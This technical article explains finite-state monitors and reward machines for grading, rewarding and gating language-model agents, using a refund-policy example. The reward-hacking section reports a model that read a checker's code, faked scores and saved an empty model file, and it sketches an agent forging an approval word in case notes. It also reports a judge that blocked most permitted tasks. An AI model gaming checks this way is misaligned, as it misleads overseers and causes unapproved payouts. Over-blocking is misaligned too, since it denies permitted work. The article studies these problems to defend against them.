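# Finite-state task monitors as rewards and checks for language-model agents

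## What a finite-state task monitor is

A finite-state task monitor is a small program that runs alongside a software agent and tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached. It has a short list of stages, a short list of events, and a table that gives the next stage for every combination of the two. One stage means that the agent broke a rule. Software engineers have long attached monitors like this to ordinary programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with numerical rewards) have used a closely related technique since 2018 to specify an agent's rewards. In 2026 several groups applied the idea to agents that run on large language models, where the same table can grade a finished run, supply reward during training, or stop an action before it happens.

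### Agents and traces

An agent here is a language model that can call tools. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, divide it into four parts: the model, its tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the context window, which is the text the model can see. At each step the model writes some reasoning and proposes a call, such as a call to a refund tool with an amount of $40. The environment runs the call and returns a result, which is added to the context before the next step. The *trace* is the ordered record of the tool calls, with their arguments and results. It leaves out the model's private reasoning, and Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, defend this choice by arguing that reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls it leads to.

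Traces are worth examining because a final answer can hide how the agent reached it. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs on the same question about a code repository. In one, the agent searches, opens a file and answers from what it found. In the other, it gives the identical answer from memory without opening any files. A grader that checks only the answer scores both runs equally. That may be harmless for a question about code, but it is much less so in their other example, where a medical triage agent skips a required contraindication check and happens to make the right recommendation.

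### Propositions and the labelling function

Rules about raw traces are awkward to write because arguments and results can contain any text. So the designer picks a few *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about one point in the trace, such as "the agent called the refund tool". The *labelling function* decides which propositions hold at each step, and everything downstream receives only its output. It might be a physical sensor, another language model, or three lines of code that match a tool's name.

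Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, distinguish the name of an event from the process that detects it. For example, "temperature limit" is a symbol, and a sensor has to detect that the room has reached 20°C. The choice of events also determines what anyone can later state about the system. Much of the reinforcement-learning literature covers event detection only briefly. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, assume that a suitable labelling function exists, which is reasonable in a grid world where "has coffee" means "stood on the coffee square". For an agent that works through emails and database records, somebody has to write that function, and it can be wrong.

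### The refund example

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for a shop. The shop's policy requires it to authenticate the customer, obtain approval, pay the refund once, and then confirm the payment to the customer. A supervisor can withdraw the approval at any time before the refund is paid. Xiao and colleagues use a similar policy, which requires approval before a refund and caps the amount. This example adds withdrawal, which matters because it sends the task back to an earlier step.

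There are five propositions. *Authenticate* holds when an identity check returns a match, and *approve* when a request for approval comes back granted. *Withdraw approval* holds when an update to the case contains a withdrawal. *Refund* holds when the agent calls the refund tool, and *confirm* when it sends the customer the confirmation message. The monitor has six states, and this is its whole transition table:

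| Current state | authenticate | approve | withdraw approval | refund | confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | authenticated | start | start | violated | violated |
| authenticated | authenticated | approved | authenticated | violated | violated |
| approved | approved | approved | authenticated | refunded | violated |
| refunded | refunded | refunded | refunded | violated | done |
| done | done | done | done | violated | done |
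| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. An approval that arrives before authentication does not count, so the agent has to ask again. Confirming before the refund is a violation because it tells the customer that money is coming when it isn't. A withdrawal after the payment changes nothing because the money has already gone. A second refund is a violation even after the case looks finished. Another shop might reasonably choose different entries, which would give it a different monitor.

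This is a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), a machine with finitely many states and exactly one next state for each state and input. It starts in *start* and accepts a trace if it is in *done* when the trace ends. Strictly, the input at each step is a set of propositions, and five propositions make 32 possible sets. When none of the five holds, as when the agent looks up an order, the state does not change. The table covers the five sets with a single member. The other 26 cannot arise as long as each step records one call and the labelling function returns at most one label for it. A DFA still needs an entry for each of them, and in this one they all lead to *violated*.

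A good run goes like this:

| Step | What happens | Proposition | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity check returns a match | authenticate | authenticated |
| 2 | Order lookup returns a $40 purchase | none | authenticated |
| 3 | Approval request comes back granted | approve | approved |
| 4 | Agent calls the refund tool for $40 | refund | refunded |
| 5 | Agent sends the confirmation | confirm | done |

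And a bad one:

| Step | What happens | Proposition | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity check returns a match | authenticate | authenticated |
| 2 | Approval request comes back granted | approve | approved |
| 3 | Case update reports a withdrawal | withdraw approval | authenticated |
| 4 | Agent calls the refund tool for $40 | refund | violated |
| 5 | Agent sends the confirmation | confirm | violated |

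Both runs end with one $40 refund and one confirmation message, so a check on the payment records would pass both. A slightly better check that searches the trace for an approval before the refund would also pass both, because the bad run contains one. The automaton distinguishes the runs because the withdrawal at step 3 of the bad run moves it back to an earlier state. If steps 3 and 4 of that run were swapped, so that the withdrawal came just after the payment, the same five events would end in *done*.

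A run can also stop halfway, say in *approved*, with no rule broken and no refund paid. It helps to distinguish this from both success and violation. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, argue that a monitor watching an unfinished run needs at least three verdicts (true, false and inconclusive), and that it should return true or false only when no continuation could change the verdict. By that standard, *violated* is the only state in the refund monitor with a final verdict. Even *done* is inconclusive, because the agent could still pay a second time.

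### From automaton to reward machine

A DFA only accepts or rejects. A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine over propositions that also outputs a reward at each transition. In the simple form that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define, it is a tuple

⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

where U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, at which the machine stops. The function δᵤ takes a state and the set of propositions that currently hold, and returns the next state. The function δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a number, the reward. Their general version returns a whole reward function instead of a number, but the refund example does not need that.

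For the refund, U contains *start*, *authenticated*, *approved*, *refunded* and *done*; u₀ is *start*; F contains only *violated*; and δᵤ is the table above. The simplest δᵣ gives a reward of 1 for the move from *refunded* to *done*, −1 for the move from *done* to *violated*, and 0 for every other move. The total over a run is then 1 if the run ends in *done* and 0 otherwise. Other choices of δᵣ give some reward for each stage.

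### Where the idea came from

The monitoring half comes from *runtime verification*, which studies how to check a single run of a program against a stated property. Leucker and Schallhart trace it to model checking, which examines every possible run of a system and so needs a complete model of it. Runtime verification doesn't cover every possible run, but it works on systems whose internals nobody can model, such as language models. The field took its name from a workshop that began in 2001, though Bartocci and colleagues note that research on monitoring began much earlier under other names.

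Monitors came to be used as rewards because many sensible rewards depend on earlier events. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't allow for this, because it models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives two examples of rewards that don't fit: one for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier, and one for serving food only if the cook washed their hands and has done nothing to dirty them since. By 1996 Bacchus and colleagues had proposed writing such rewards in a temporal logic about the past. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes the main question in that line of work as how to make the reward memoryless again while adding as little as possible to the state.

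Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They observed that somebody has to program the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner. Their example was an office robot that fetches coffee and delivers it without stepping on the decorations. Because the learner could see the task's stages, it could use each experience to work out what reward it would have received from every stage of the machine, including stages it was not in at the time.

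The refund shows why adding the monitor's state solves the memory problem. If the environment's state holds only the customer's account and the order, the good run and the bad run look identical at the moment of payment, when both make the same call for $40. No function of the account, the order and the call can reward one run and refuse the other. With the monitor's state added, the good run is at (account, order, *approved*) and the bad run is at (account, order, *authenticated*), so a function of the current step can treat them differently. Toro Icarte and colleagues state the general result that when the pair of environment state and machine state is used as the new state, every policy earns the same expected return in the enlarged, memoryless process as in the original task. Ordinary learning algorithms then apply without changes.

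Tracking the machine's state helps somewhat less with language-model agents than it did with the office robot. The robot's policy took only the current square as input, so it needed the machine's state to act well. A language-model agent already chooses each action based on the whole interaction so far, or as much of it as fits in the context window. Most of the benefit therefore goes to whoever computes the reward or the verdict, who needs only the latest step and the name of one state and never has to reread the trace. For Xiao and colleagues, this means that the computation needed to check an event does not grow with the length of the run.

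Reward machines can express loops, branches and sequences, but Toro Icarte and colleagues note that they cannot count without limit. Three extra states are enough to enforce a rule of "at most three refunds", but no finite automaton can enforce a rule that refunds must never outnumber approvals over a run of any length. Xiao and colleagues get around this by keeping counters outside the automaton and giving it propositions such as "the amount is at most $42". The automaton stays small, but only because the arithmetic has moved into the propositions.

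### Three uses of one machine

The simplest use of a monitor is to score finished runs. The scorer replays a recorded trace through the monitor's transition table and uses the last state to report the run as *done*, *violated* or unfinished, along with the step where any violation occurred. This is called offline monitoring in runtime verification, and it always gives the same trace the same verdict.

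The machine can also reward an agent during training, through δᵣ or a more elaborate reward. Or it can sit between the agent and its tools and check each proposed call before it runs, which is called *gating*. In the bad run above, a refund from *authenticated* leads to *violated*, so a gate would block step 4 and the $40 would stay in the shop's account. Gating can stop a forbidden refund, but it cannot make the agent send a required confirmation, and the confirmation is only definitely missing when the run ends.

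Xiao and colleagues use the same automata for scoring and gating. Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules for scoring, gating and training, partly so that the three cannot become inconsistent. They write the rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, instead of drawing up a table by hand.

### Rewards and training

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result of a run, such as whether the payment records are right or the tests pass. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it does not measure the quality of the steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a multi-turn coding task with reward for whole runs only. This reward rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

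A *process reward* is a reward for intermediate steps or stages. In a small grid game where Zhu and colleagues had exact values for every move, process rewards kept performance steadier when the agent had few turns. They warn that exact values are rarely available in realistic tasks. A monitor could supply a rougher signal with little computation, but it would show that the task has reached *approved*, not that the last step was a good one.

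The usual alternative is a *process reward model*, or PRM, a learned model that scores each step of a run. It can score steps that nobody wrote a rule for. But its criteria are spread through the weights of a neural network, so nobody can look one up and correct it as they could a cell in a table.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is the training method that comes up most often in this work. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for agents. The method samples several runs of the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

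advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Say four refund runs earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With an outcome reward, every token in a run gets that run's advantage. If all four runs fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all 0 and the runs provide no training signal. This is a problem on long tasks. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's reward may come only after dozens of exchanges with its environment, and adds rewards for milestones for that reason.

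### Reward hacking and the central question

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan (2026) turned a set of classic safety puzzles into text and found that models scored well on the visible reward but worse on a hidden safety objective, even without training on the puzzles. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap.

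An automaton blocks some shortcuts. The refund machine reaches *done* only after an authentication, an approval still in force at payment, and exactly one refund, in that order. An agent rewarded by this machine gains nothing by skipping the approval.

But suppose the labelling function marks *approve* whenever the word "approved" appears in the case notes, and the agent has a tool for writing case notes. If the agent writes the word itself, the automaton moves to *approved*, the refund goes through, and the agent receives the full reward. The shop has then paid out money that nobody approved, even though every cell of the table is correct.

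*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks that contained shortcuts, and found exploits in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) of runs. One task was a five-step machine-learning pipeline that ended in training a model and evaluating it. The checker tested whether a report file contained three scores and whether a model file existed. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible scores, saved an empty file with the model file's name, and passed. Thaman calls this sequence manipulation, since the agent faked the outputs of steps it had skipped.

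An automaton that used only those two tests would also have accepted the run, whatever states it had. Also requiring a call to the training script before the report would have caught this trick, but another agent might then get around the check by calling the script on a single row of data.

The main question about finite-state task monitors is whether their explicit structure removes exploits or moves them into the propositions. It probably does some of both, and the proportions matter. Moving them could still help, because five small tests are easier to read, attack and repair than a learned scorer with billions of parameters. That advantage disappears if people trust the diagram and stop examining the tests. The most direct way to answer the question is to keep the agent, task and tests fixed, add or remove the automaton, then count the remaining exploits and record where they enter.

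## Choosing the events the monitor can see

The refund monitor's table has thirty cells, and a careful reader can check them in a few minutes. The five propositions it takes as input take longer to check, because each one depends on an unstated decision about what counts as evidence. *Approve* could mean that the approval tool returned "granted", that the approvals database holds a live record for this order, or that a language model read the conversation and concluded that a supervisor had agreed. All three definitions work with the same table, but they differ in cost and in how they go wrong.

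### Actions and facts about the world

A proposition can describe an action the agent took or a result of its actions. The trace shows whether the agent ran the test command, but it is only indirect evidence that the tests pass on the final files. The agent may have run the tests on an old copy, or edited a file after they passed.

In the refund monitor, *refund* describes an action. It holds when the agent calls the refund tool, even if the call fails. Suppose the payment provider rejects the call because the customer's card has expired. The monitor still moves to *refunded*. If the agent then sends the confirmation, the run ends in *done* although the customer has not received the refund. If the agent sensibly tries again instead, the second call moves the monitor to *violated*, although the customer has not been refunded twice.

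Redefining *refund* to hold only when the tool returns success fixes both cases but breaks gating, because a gate has to decide before the tool runs, when there is no result yet. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, tests the call and the history before execution and the result once the tool returns. They also separate what the agent controls (its calls and their arguments) from what the environment controls (results, user input and permissions). For the refund, this suggests replacing the one proposition with three, *refund requested*, *refund paid* and *refund failed*, and adding a state for a request still waiting for its result. A failure would return the monitor to *approved*, and a second request during the wait would be a violation.

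Facts about the world can also become outdated. A test run at step 10 doesn't show whether a file still works after the agent edits it at step 12. The monitor can treat this like a withdrawn approval, with an *edit* event that moves the monitor back to an earlier state. This works only if the monitor detects every way of changing a file, including shell commands. For scoring, it is simpler to ignore the agent's own test runs and run the tests again on the final files.

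### Exact tests on the trace

The cheapest labelling function compares recorded fields with fixed values. ContrAgent has a fixed vocabulary of such tests. The main ones are below, with refund examples added:

| What the test reads | What it checks | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The agent calls a given tool | The agent calls the refund tool |
| Argument | A field matches a pattern or belongs to an allowed set | The currency is dollars |
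| Argument and context | A field equals a value stored earlier | The refund goes to the authenticated customer's account |
| Result | The tool's output matches a pattern | The approval request returns "granted" |
| Text | The model's input or output matches a pattern | The message contains the payment reference |
| Permission | The caller holds a given permission | The agent may issue refunds |
| Number | An argument is within a bound | The amount is at most $42 |
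| Counter | Calls, consecutive calls or tokens so far are within a bound | The agent has made at most one refund call |
| Clock | Time since an event is within a bound | The approval is less than an hour old |

The original five propositions don't tie the authentication to the refund, so an agent could authenticate one customer, refund another, and finish in *done*. Because the automaton has no variables in which to keep a customer's name, the labelling function has to compare the refund call's argument with the stored context to check that the customer is the same.

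These tests add very little delay. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on agents, their whole check added 0.16 milliseconds per call, compared with roughly 50 for a trained classifier and 500 for a filter that used a language model. The tests also give the same result each time they run on the same input, so they repeat their errors. For example, a pattern that searches for "granted" will always miss "approved" and accept "not granted".

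Such errors can be very rare when tool results are well structured. SOPBench is a benchmark of customer-service procedures whose key events are simple, such as whether a call succeeded. Xiao and colleagues set the most influential proposition to its true value in 5,435 unsafe SOPBench traces. This raised the share of violations caught only from 75.1% to 75.4%, and they attribute the remaining undetected violations to missing rules.

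A monitor can check only the information in the recorded events. For τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, the same researchers kept the 37 policy rules that they could decide from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out rules that needed facts from the database. Matching also depends on how the data is worded. To detect data from an untrusted source, ContrAgent checks whether a value in a call appeared earlier in a tool's output and not in the user's message. This catches a copied email address but not information that the model has rewritten. All these checks assume that the agent framework records events accurately.

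### Queries to the tool's real state

The labelling function can look up database facts that are missing from the trace. For *refund paid*, it could read the payment ledger, and for *the tests pass*, it could run the tests in a clean copy of the repository. Direct checks like these are usually the best evidence for a proposition about the world. They can also settle cases that the trace cannot, such as a refund call that times out after the money has been sent.

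Detecting events in a simulator takes little extra work, because the labelling function can read the simulator's internal state. Parac and Ardon (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that such access may not exist for real-world or image-based tasks. A shop does have a ledger to read, but each lookup needs read access and a network call, and somebody has to maintain the query when the database changes.

The errors mostly concern timing and scope. A ledger may list a payment as pending for two days. If several agents handle the same account, a balance read at step 4 can be out of date by step 5. A query for "a $40 refund on this account" will also find last month's refund, so the query must include the order number.

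### Generated code

Writing exact tests for every new environment is slow, but a language model can do much of it. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a task description and an image of the environment. The model wrote a reward machine, the labelling functions in Python, and a short instruction for each state. A second model criticised the drafts over several rounds, and a person could approve or correct the result.

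The generated code was good enough to train agents. In three long grid puzzles with keys and locked doors, the agent with the generated machine earned near-perfect reward. An agent without the machine, an agent with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly all made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world that rewarded only mining a diamond, an agent with another generated machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine the diamond.

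Generated code takes as little compute to run as any other exact test, and a person can read it. Its errors are ordinary bugs and misreadings of the task. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had open models of various sizes generate machines and code for 1,000 tasks, and the larger models were correct more often. One model, Mistral-Small, was better at producing a valid machine than correct labelling code, so a sound machine can come with faulty event tests. The grader was also a language model, so the scores are less certain than if the researchers had run the code on traces with known labels.

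Generated code still needs definite data to read. In these experiments it could inspect the environment's state, but when a supervisor gives approval by email, there is no "approved" field for the code to check.

### Learned classifiers and vision models

When the evidence is an image or free text, the labelling function can be a trained classifier. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) collected recordings of an environment, each step labelled with propositions such as "the drawer is open", and trained a neural network to predict the labels. They could then use the network with any reward machine over the same propositions, without new labels.

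This reuse worked on tasks outside the training data. In one environment, a simulated robot handled boxes and drawers, and the agent learned to pick up three boxes in order even though no recording involved more than one box. Li and colleagues also trained a single network to predict the reward for each whole task. In the robot environment, the agent trained on that network earned high predicted reward but almost no true reward. This is decent evidence for learning a few small labels instead of one large score. However, a hand-written function labelled the recordings, so somebody had already solved the detection problem in simulation. Li and colleagues also warn that the propositions can be ambiguous.

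Parac and Ardon avoid most of the hand labelling by showing a recorded episode to a pretrained vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, and asking at which steps a given proposition holds. They mainly compare this with asking a vision-language model whether the whole task is complete. On a task that required visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order, agents trained with the proposition labels succeeded every time, while those trained with whole-task judgements succeeded 14% of the time. On a task that required closing and locking a drawer and a window, the success rates were 53% and 9%. Experts wrote the propositions and machines for these training runs, so the results measure how useful the model's labels are, not how well it can design a monitor.

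Querying the large model at every step was impractical for live training, so Parac and Ardon trained a small classifier on its answers. In the grid world, agents using this classifier performed as well as those using one trained on true labels. Elsewhere, accuracy varied a lot between propositions. The vision model was least reliable at recognising that a drawer or window was closed. Measuring such error rates still requires some hand-labelled recordings.

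### A language model as judge

Some propositions are about meaning, such as "the supervisor agreed" or "the agent explained why the refund was refused". A language-model judge may be the only practical way to decide them. Each verdict requires a model call, and the judge can give a different verdict on the same trace when run again.

Xiao and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether exact tests work better than a language model's judgment. On SOPBench, a second language model checked every call against the written procedure. It blocked 98% of forbidden actions, but it also blocked so many others that agents completed only 24% of permitted tasks, down from 91% without it. It added about 1.3 seconds per task, ten times as much as the exact tests. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, exact tests scored 91.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while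 GPT-4o scored 74.4%. But a judge built on Gemini 2 with a memory of earlier cases beat the exact tests, which missed unsafe records that had to be judged by their meaning.

In both experiments, the judge answered a broad question. For a monitor, the question could be much narrower, such as "does this message approve a refund for order 1182?" Parac and Ardon's results with images give some reason to expect judges to do better on narrow questions, though conversations may differ. The judge should also read only the supervisor's messages, since an agent in training could learn to write text that triggers it.

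### How small errors add up

Suppose a judge looks for an approval at every step of a 40-step run, and at each step where there is none it wrongly reports one 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

So a detector that is right 98% of the time at each step goes wrong in more than half of the runs. The automaton makes this worse because a single error can persist. A false *approve* in *authenticated* moves the monitor to *approved*, which is *latched*, so the monitor stays there until some other event changes its state, even if the detector correctly answers "no approval" thirty times afterwards. To keep the chance of a false approval below 5% per run, the false-approval rate per step would have to be about 0.13%.

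Calling the judge fewer times is often easier. If an exact test calls it only when a new supervisor message arrives, and three arrive during the run, the chance of a false approval falls to about 6% with the same judge.

The damage from a false event also depends on the monitor's state. A false *approve* in *start* does nothing, but a false *refund* in any state except *approved* leads to *violated*, which the monitor never leaves. The events that lead to *violated* therefore need the strictest tests.

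Errors are rarely independent in practice. A judge that misreads a message will probably misread it again at the next step. For the same average error rate, correlated errors affect fewer runs, but asking the judge twice gives little protection against them.

### Thresholds and beliefs

Many detectors return a probability, and a designer can count the event as real when that probability is above some threshold. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) tested this method on a robot that fetches coffee in a simulated office, with sensors set so that a detection was correct with probability 0.8. The agent learned the task with a threshold of 0.7 but learned nothing with 0.9, because no detection passed the threshold. A language model's scores would vary more, so the failure might be less complete, but the designer would still have to know roughly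 how reliable the detector is.

That reliability depends on how rare the event is. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a case in which coffee is available on 2 of 108 squares. The sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it isn't. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot has really found coffee is

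(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Instead of rounding 0.65 up to "yes", the monitor can keep a *belief*, a probability for each automaton state. At each step it updates the belief by

bₜ₊₁(u′) = Σᵤ Σ_L bₜ(u) · P(L) · [δᵤ(u, L) = u′]

Here bₜ(u) is the current probability of state u, and P(L) is the probability that the propositions in L, and no others, hold at this step. The bracket is 1 if the machine moves from u to u′ on L, and 0 otherwise. In the coffee example, after one detection the probability is about 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for "no coffee yet". The policy receives these probabilities as input, and the agent's reward becomes an expected reward over the possible states.

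The update overcounts repeated evidence. If the robot stays on the same square and the sensor keeps firing, the belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the robot has learned nothing new. A judge that rereads one ambiguous email at every step would inflate the belief in the same way. Parac and colleagues note that a recurrent network can learn to correct for this but needs perfect labels during training. They found little practical harm in their experiments.

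Whether beliefs help is less clear than the mathematics suggests. Parac and Ardon compared several ways of tracking the machine's state in their robot environment. These are the success rates:

| Task | Labels taken as true | Simple belief | Belief with task structure | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
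| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The simple belief described above did no better than trusting every label. The gains came from adding knowledge about which events can happen when. A locked drawer cannot open, so a report of an open drawer is probably false if the drawer was locked a moment ago. Similarly, in the refund example, no approval can arrive before somebody has asked for one. Results varied considerably between training runs, especially on the locking task, but the gaps on the first two tasks are large.

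Parac and Ardon also randomly flipped 2% of the labels in their grid world. On two tasks, the belief with task structure kept success at 0.79 and 0.85, while treating the labels as true reduced it to 0.55 and 0.70. Where the vision model's labels were accurate, all the methods performed about equally well.

Using a belief for gating only postpones the threshold. If the belief in *approved* is 0.65, the gate must still allow or block the $40 refund. But the shop can set the threshold according to what a wrong payment would cost, and send doubtful cases to a person.

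### Learning the machine from noisy traces

All of this assumes somebody has written the automaton. Parać and colleagues' 2024 method, PROB-IRM, learns it from noisy traces while the agent trains. For each recorded run, it draws several possible clean traces, including each event with the probability the detector assigned to it. Each distinct clean trace becomes an example, and the more often it was drawn, the larger the penalty for getting it wrong. A logic-learning program then searches for the machine that minimises its length plus the penalties for the examples it gets wrong. The program can therefore treat a strange trace as sensor error instead of adding a state to explain it. If the machine's state probabilities at the end of runs disagree too much with the known outcomes, PROB-IRM learns a new machine and restarts the policy.

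In the 2024 experiments, agents with one or two noisy sensors usually did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, except in some of the noisiest settings. Parać and colleagues concluded that when every sensor is noisy, detections must be correct at least 75% of the time for the method to be practical. At 50%, training did not finish within 24 hours.

The 2026 version replaces lookup tables with a neural policy and adds a continuous world of moving balls. It again performed nearly as well as hand-written machines on most tasks. A learner that assumed perfect labels got much worse under noise, and a recurrent network with no machine failed all three office tasks. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the learned machine beat the hand-written one on the coffee task. The hand-written machine could jump from start to finish if the coffee and office sensors fired together. The chance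 of this was small at each step, but it accumulated until false jumps ended episodes early, much as false approvals accumulate over 40 steps.

Long tasks remain hard when sensors make mistakes. Parac and colleagues found that with sensors that were right 80% of the time, the robot performed well when it had to visit up to three places in order, somewhat worse with four, and very poorly with five. If each recorded event is right with probability 0.8, a record of three events is entirely right about half the time, and a record of five about a third of the time. They also tried trained classifiers as sensors, with average F1 scores ranging from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the event. Learned and hand-written machines both fell short of full performance.

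PROB-IRM also assumes that the learner knows for certain whether each run succeeded, failed or stopped partway. A simulated office can provide this information. For refunds, somebody would have to determine whether the right customer received the right amount with a valid approval in every training run. That requires much of the same detection work that using noisy labels was meant to avoid.

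## Writing the rules and compiling them into an automaton

The refund table has only six states, so it can be written by hand. A shop with thirty policies would need a much larger table, and no cell would show which policy it came from. The usual solution is to write each policy as a separate formula and have a program compute the automaton. The formulas are in *linear temporal logic on finite traces* (LTLf), a language for statements about order in runs that end.

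### The operators

LTLf combines propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→), and adds four main operators about time:

| Operator | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| X p (next) | there is a next step and p holds there |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at a later step |
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |

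In ContrAgent, "next" means the agent's next action, and a tool's result belongs to the same step as the call.

"Until" is easy to misuse because it requires q to happen. The formula ¬refund U approve forbids refunds before the first approval, but it is also false for a run in which the supervisor refuses and the agent correctly issues no refund. The *weak until*, p W q, also accepts runs in which p holds to the end. Xiao and colleagues use both versions. One of their example contracts requires an approval, while their rule for refunds after a policy check also accepts runs with no refund.

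Five formulas reproduce the refund table:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| No refund until authentication and then approval | ¬refund W (authenticate ∧ (¬refund W approve)) |
| After a withdrawal, no refund until a new approval | G(withdraw → (¬refund W approve)) |
| At most one refund | G(refund → ¬X F refund) |
| No confirmation before the refund | ¬confirm W refund |
| The agent eventually confirms | F confirm |

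As long as each step has at most one proposition, a trace satisfies all five formulas exactly when the refund monitor ends in *done*.

### From a formula to its automaton

One way to build the automaton is *formula progression*. After each event, a program rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. The rewriting uses identities that separate the current step from the later ones:

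- F p is true if p holds now, or F p is true from the next step on.
- G p is true if p holds now, and G p is true for any steps that remain.
- p W q is true if q holds now, or if p holds now and p W q is true for any steps that remain.

Take "no refund before approval", ¬refund W approve. If the first event is an approval, the rule has nothing left to require, and the remaining formula is "true". If it is a refund, the remaining formula is "false". After any other event, the formula stays as it was. Each distinct remaining formula becomes a state:

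| What remains | approve | refund | anything else | Accept if the run ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬refund W approve | true | false | no change | yes |
| true | true | true | true | yes |
| false | false | false | false | no |

The last column gives the value of the remaining formula on an empty trace. "Always" and "weak until" are true there because no step can break them, while "eventually" is false.

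The rule "every refund is eventually confirmed" is written G(refund → F confirm). After a refund, the rest of the trace must satisfy both F confirm and the original formula. A confirmation removes F confirm. The automaton therefore has two states, one in which a confirmation is due and one in which none is, and it accepts only in the second. If another refund arrives while a confirmation is due, the rewriting adds a second copy of F confirm. The program must treat the two copies as equivalent to one, or it would keep creating new states. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) handles this by treating formulas that are equivalent in propositional logic as one state.

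In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) first build a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, and then convert it to a DFA with standard algorithms.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

When a run has ended, a formula is either true or false of it. While the run continues, De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts:

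| Verdict | The trace so far | Possible continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | satisfies the rule | all satisfy it |
| Currently satisfied | satisfies the rule | at least one violates it |
| Currently violated | violates the rule | at least one satisfies it |
| Permanently violated | violates the rule | all violate it |

This divides Leucker and Schallhart's "inconclusive" into two cases, according to what the result would be if the run stopped now. The verdict depends only on the automaton's state, so a program can label all the states in advance. A state's verdict is permanent if the states reachable from it are all accepting or all rejecting. In the refund monitor, *violated* is permanently violated, *done* is currently satisfied, and the other four states are currently violated.

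The two example rules behave differently over a normal run:

| Event | No refund before approval | Every refund is eventually confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| authenticate | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| approve | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| refund | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| confirm | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |

Without the approval, the refund would permanently violate the first rule, because no later event could undo the violation. The second rule never gets a permanent verdict, because the agent could still send the confirmation at the next step, however long the customer has waited.

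The first rule is a *safety* property, meaning that every violation becomes irreparable at some definite step. The second is a *liveness* property, meaning that any unfinished run can still be completed in a way that satisfies it. Xiao et al. and Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave the final decision on liveness rules to the end of the run.

A deadline makes most violations visible earlier. The formula G(refund → X confirm) is permanently violated as soon as the agent follows a refund with anything other than a confirmation. If the agent stops after the refund, the monitor still needs a check at the end. The deadline would also penalize an agent for harmlessly looking up the order number before writing the confirmation.

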